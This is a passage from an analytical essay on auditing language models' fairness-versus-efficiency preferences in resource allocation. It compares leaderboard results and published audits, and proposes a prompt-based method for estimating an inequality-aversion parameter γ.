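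Weighting fairness differently changes the results a lot. If we squared fairness before multiplying it by ROI, random assignment would beat all 20 models. If we took the square root of fairness instead, random assignment would beat only two, and the efficiency strategy would easily win. These results are approximate because they use each allocator's average fairness and ROI rather than averaging its scores across simulations. The leaderboard was supposed to help with the question of how much equality is worth, but its ranking depends heavily on an unexplained choice about how to answer that question.

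### What other audits measure

Other audits seem to contradict the utilitarian reading, and each other. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models mostly chose efficient allocations even when the payoffs were very unequal, while human respondents were more willing to give up efficiency. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on dilemmas about medical resources. All of them chose justice more often than any other principle of medical ethics, in 57% to 70% of comparisons, and usually interpreted it as an equal division of resources. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), most models were more likely than humans to call an allocation fair if it was envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share, and less likely to accept weaker standards of fairness.

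These findings are compatible because the audits measure different things, none of which is γ. In the first study, an allocation is efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing. Every Atkinson rule ranks an efficient allocation above the wasteful ones it improves on, so choosing it is not evidence of utilitarianism. The humans who chose equal but wasteful allocations resemble the strict egalitarians in the health surveys.

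Dividing resources equally is not the same as giving priority to the worse off. If one patient needs twice as much treatment as another to reach the same health, equal amounts leave the first patient worse off, and a prioritarian would often give that patient more. The models in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* chose options based on need less often than options based on equal shares. Envy-freeness also leaves out welfare levels. It requires only that no one prefers another person's share to their own, which can be true even when one person has a far better life.

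*EconEvals* (2025) better separates a model's values from its skill. In one test, a model assigns tasks to workers and must trade off total efficiency against equal pay. The researchers also run versions with only one goal, to measure how well the model can pursue efficiency or equality when told to. The same check would help with the mayors. If a model told to maximise ROI still reached only 50, its ordinary allocations would be weak evidence of how much it valued efficiency.

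Nobody seems to have published an audit that estimates γ for a language model or varies the stakes as the calibration theorems do. Such an audit would be even easier to run than the same test on people. An auditor could state everyone's welfare in the prompt, so that the model didn't have to predict anything. The prompt could then include small trades, such as (49.1, 51) for (50, 50), at many welfare levels, along with large ones, such as (42, 1,000) for (50, 50). Fitting a single γ to all the answers would hide any conflict between those about small trades and those about large ones.

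The questions would also have to vary in wording and describe the same lives in different units, since a model might favour pairs of equal round numbers. When Shi and colleagues added a threat of penalties for inequality to the mayor's instructions, average fairness rose by 0.08 and average ROI fell by 6.26. If a sentence in the prompt can similarly shift a model's estimated γ, the estimate depends on the prompt as well as the model, and anyone deploying the model would need to repeat the audit with the instructions they plan to use.
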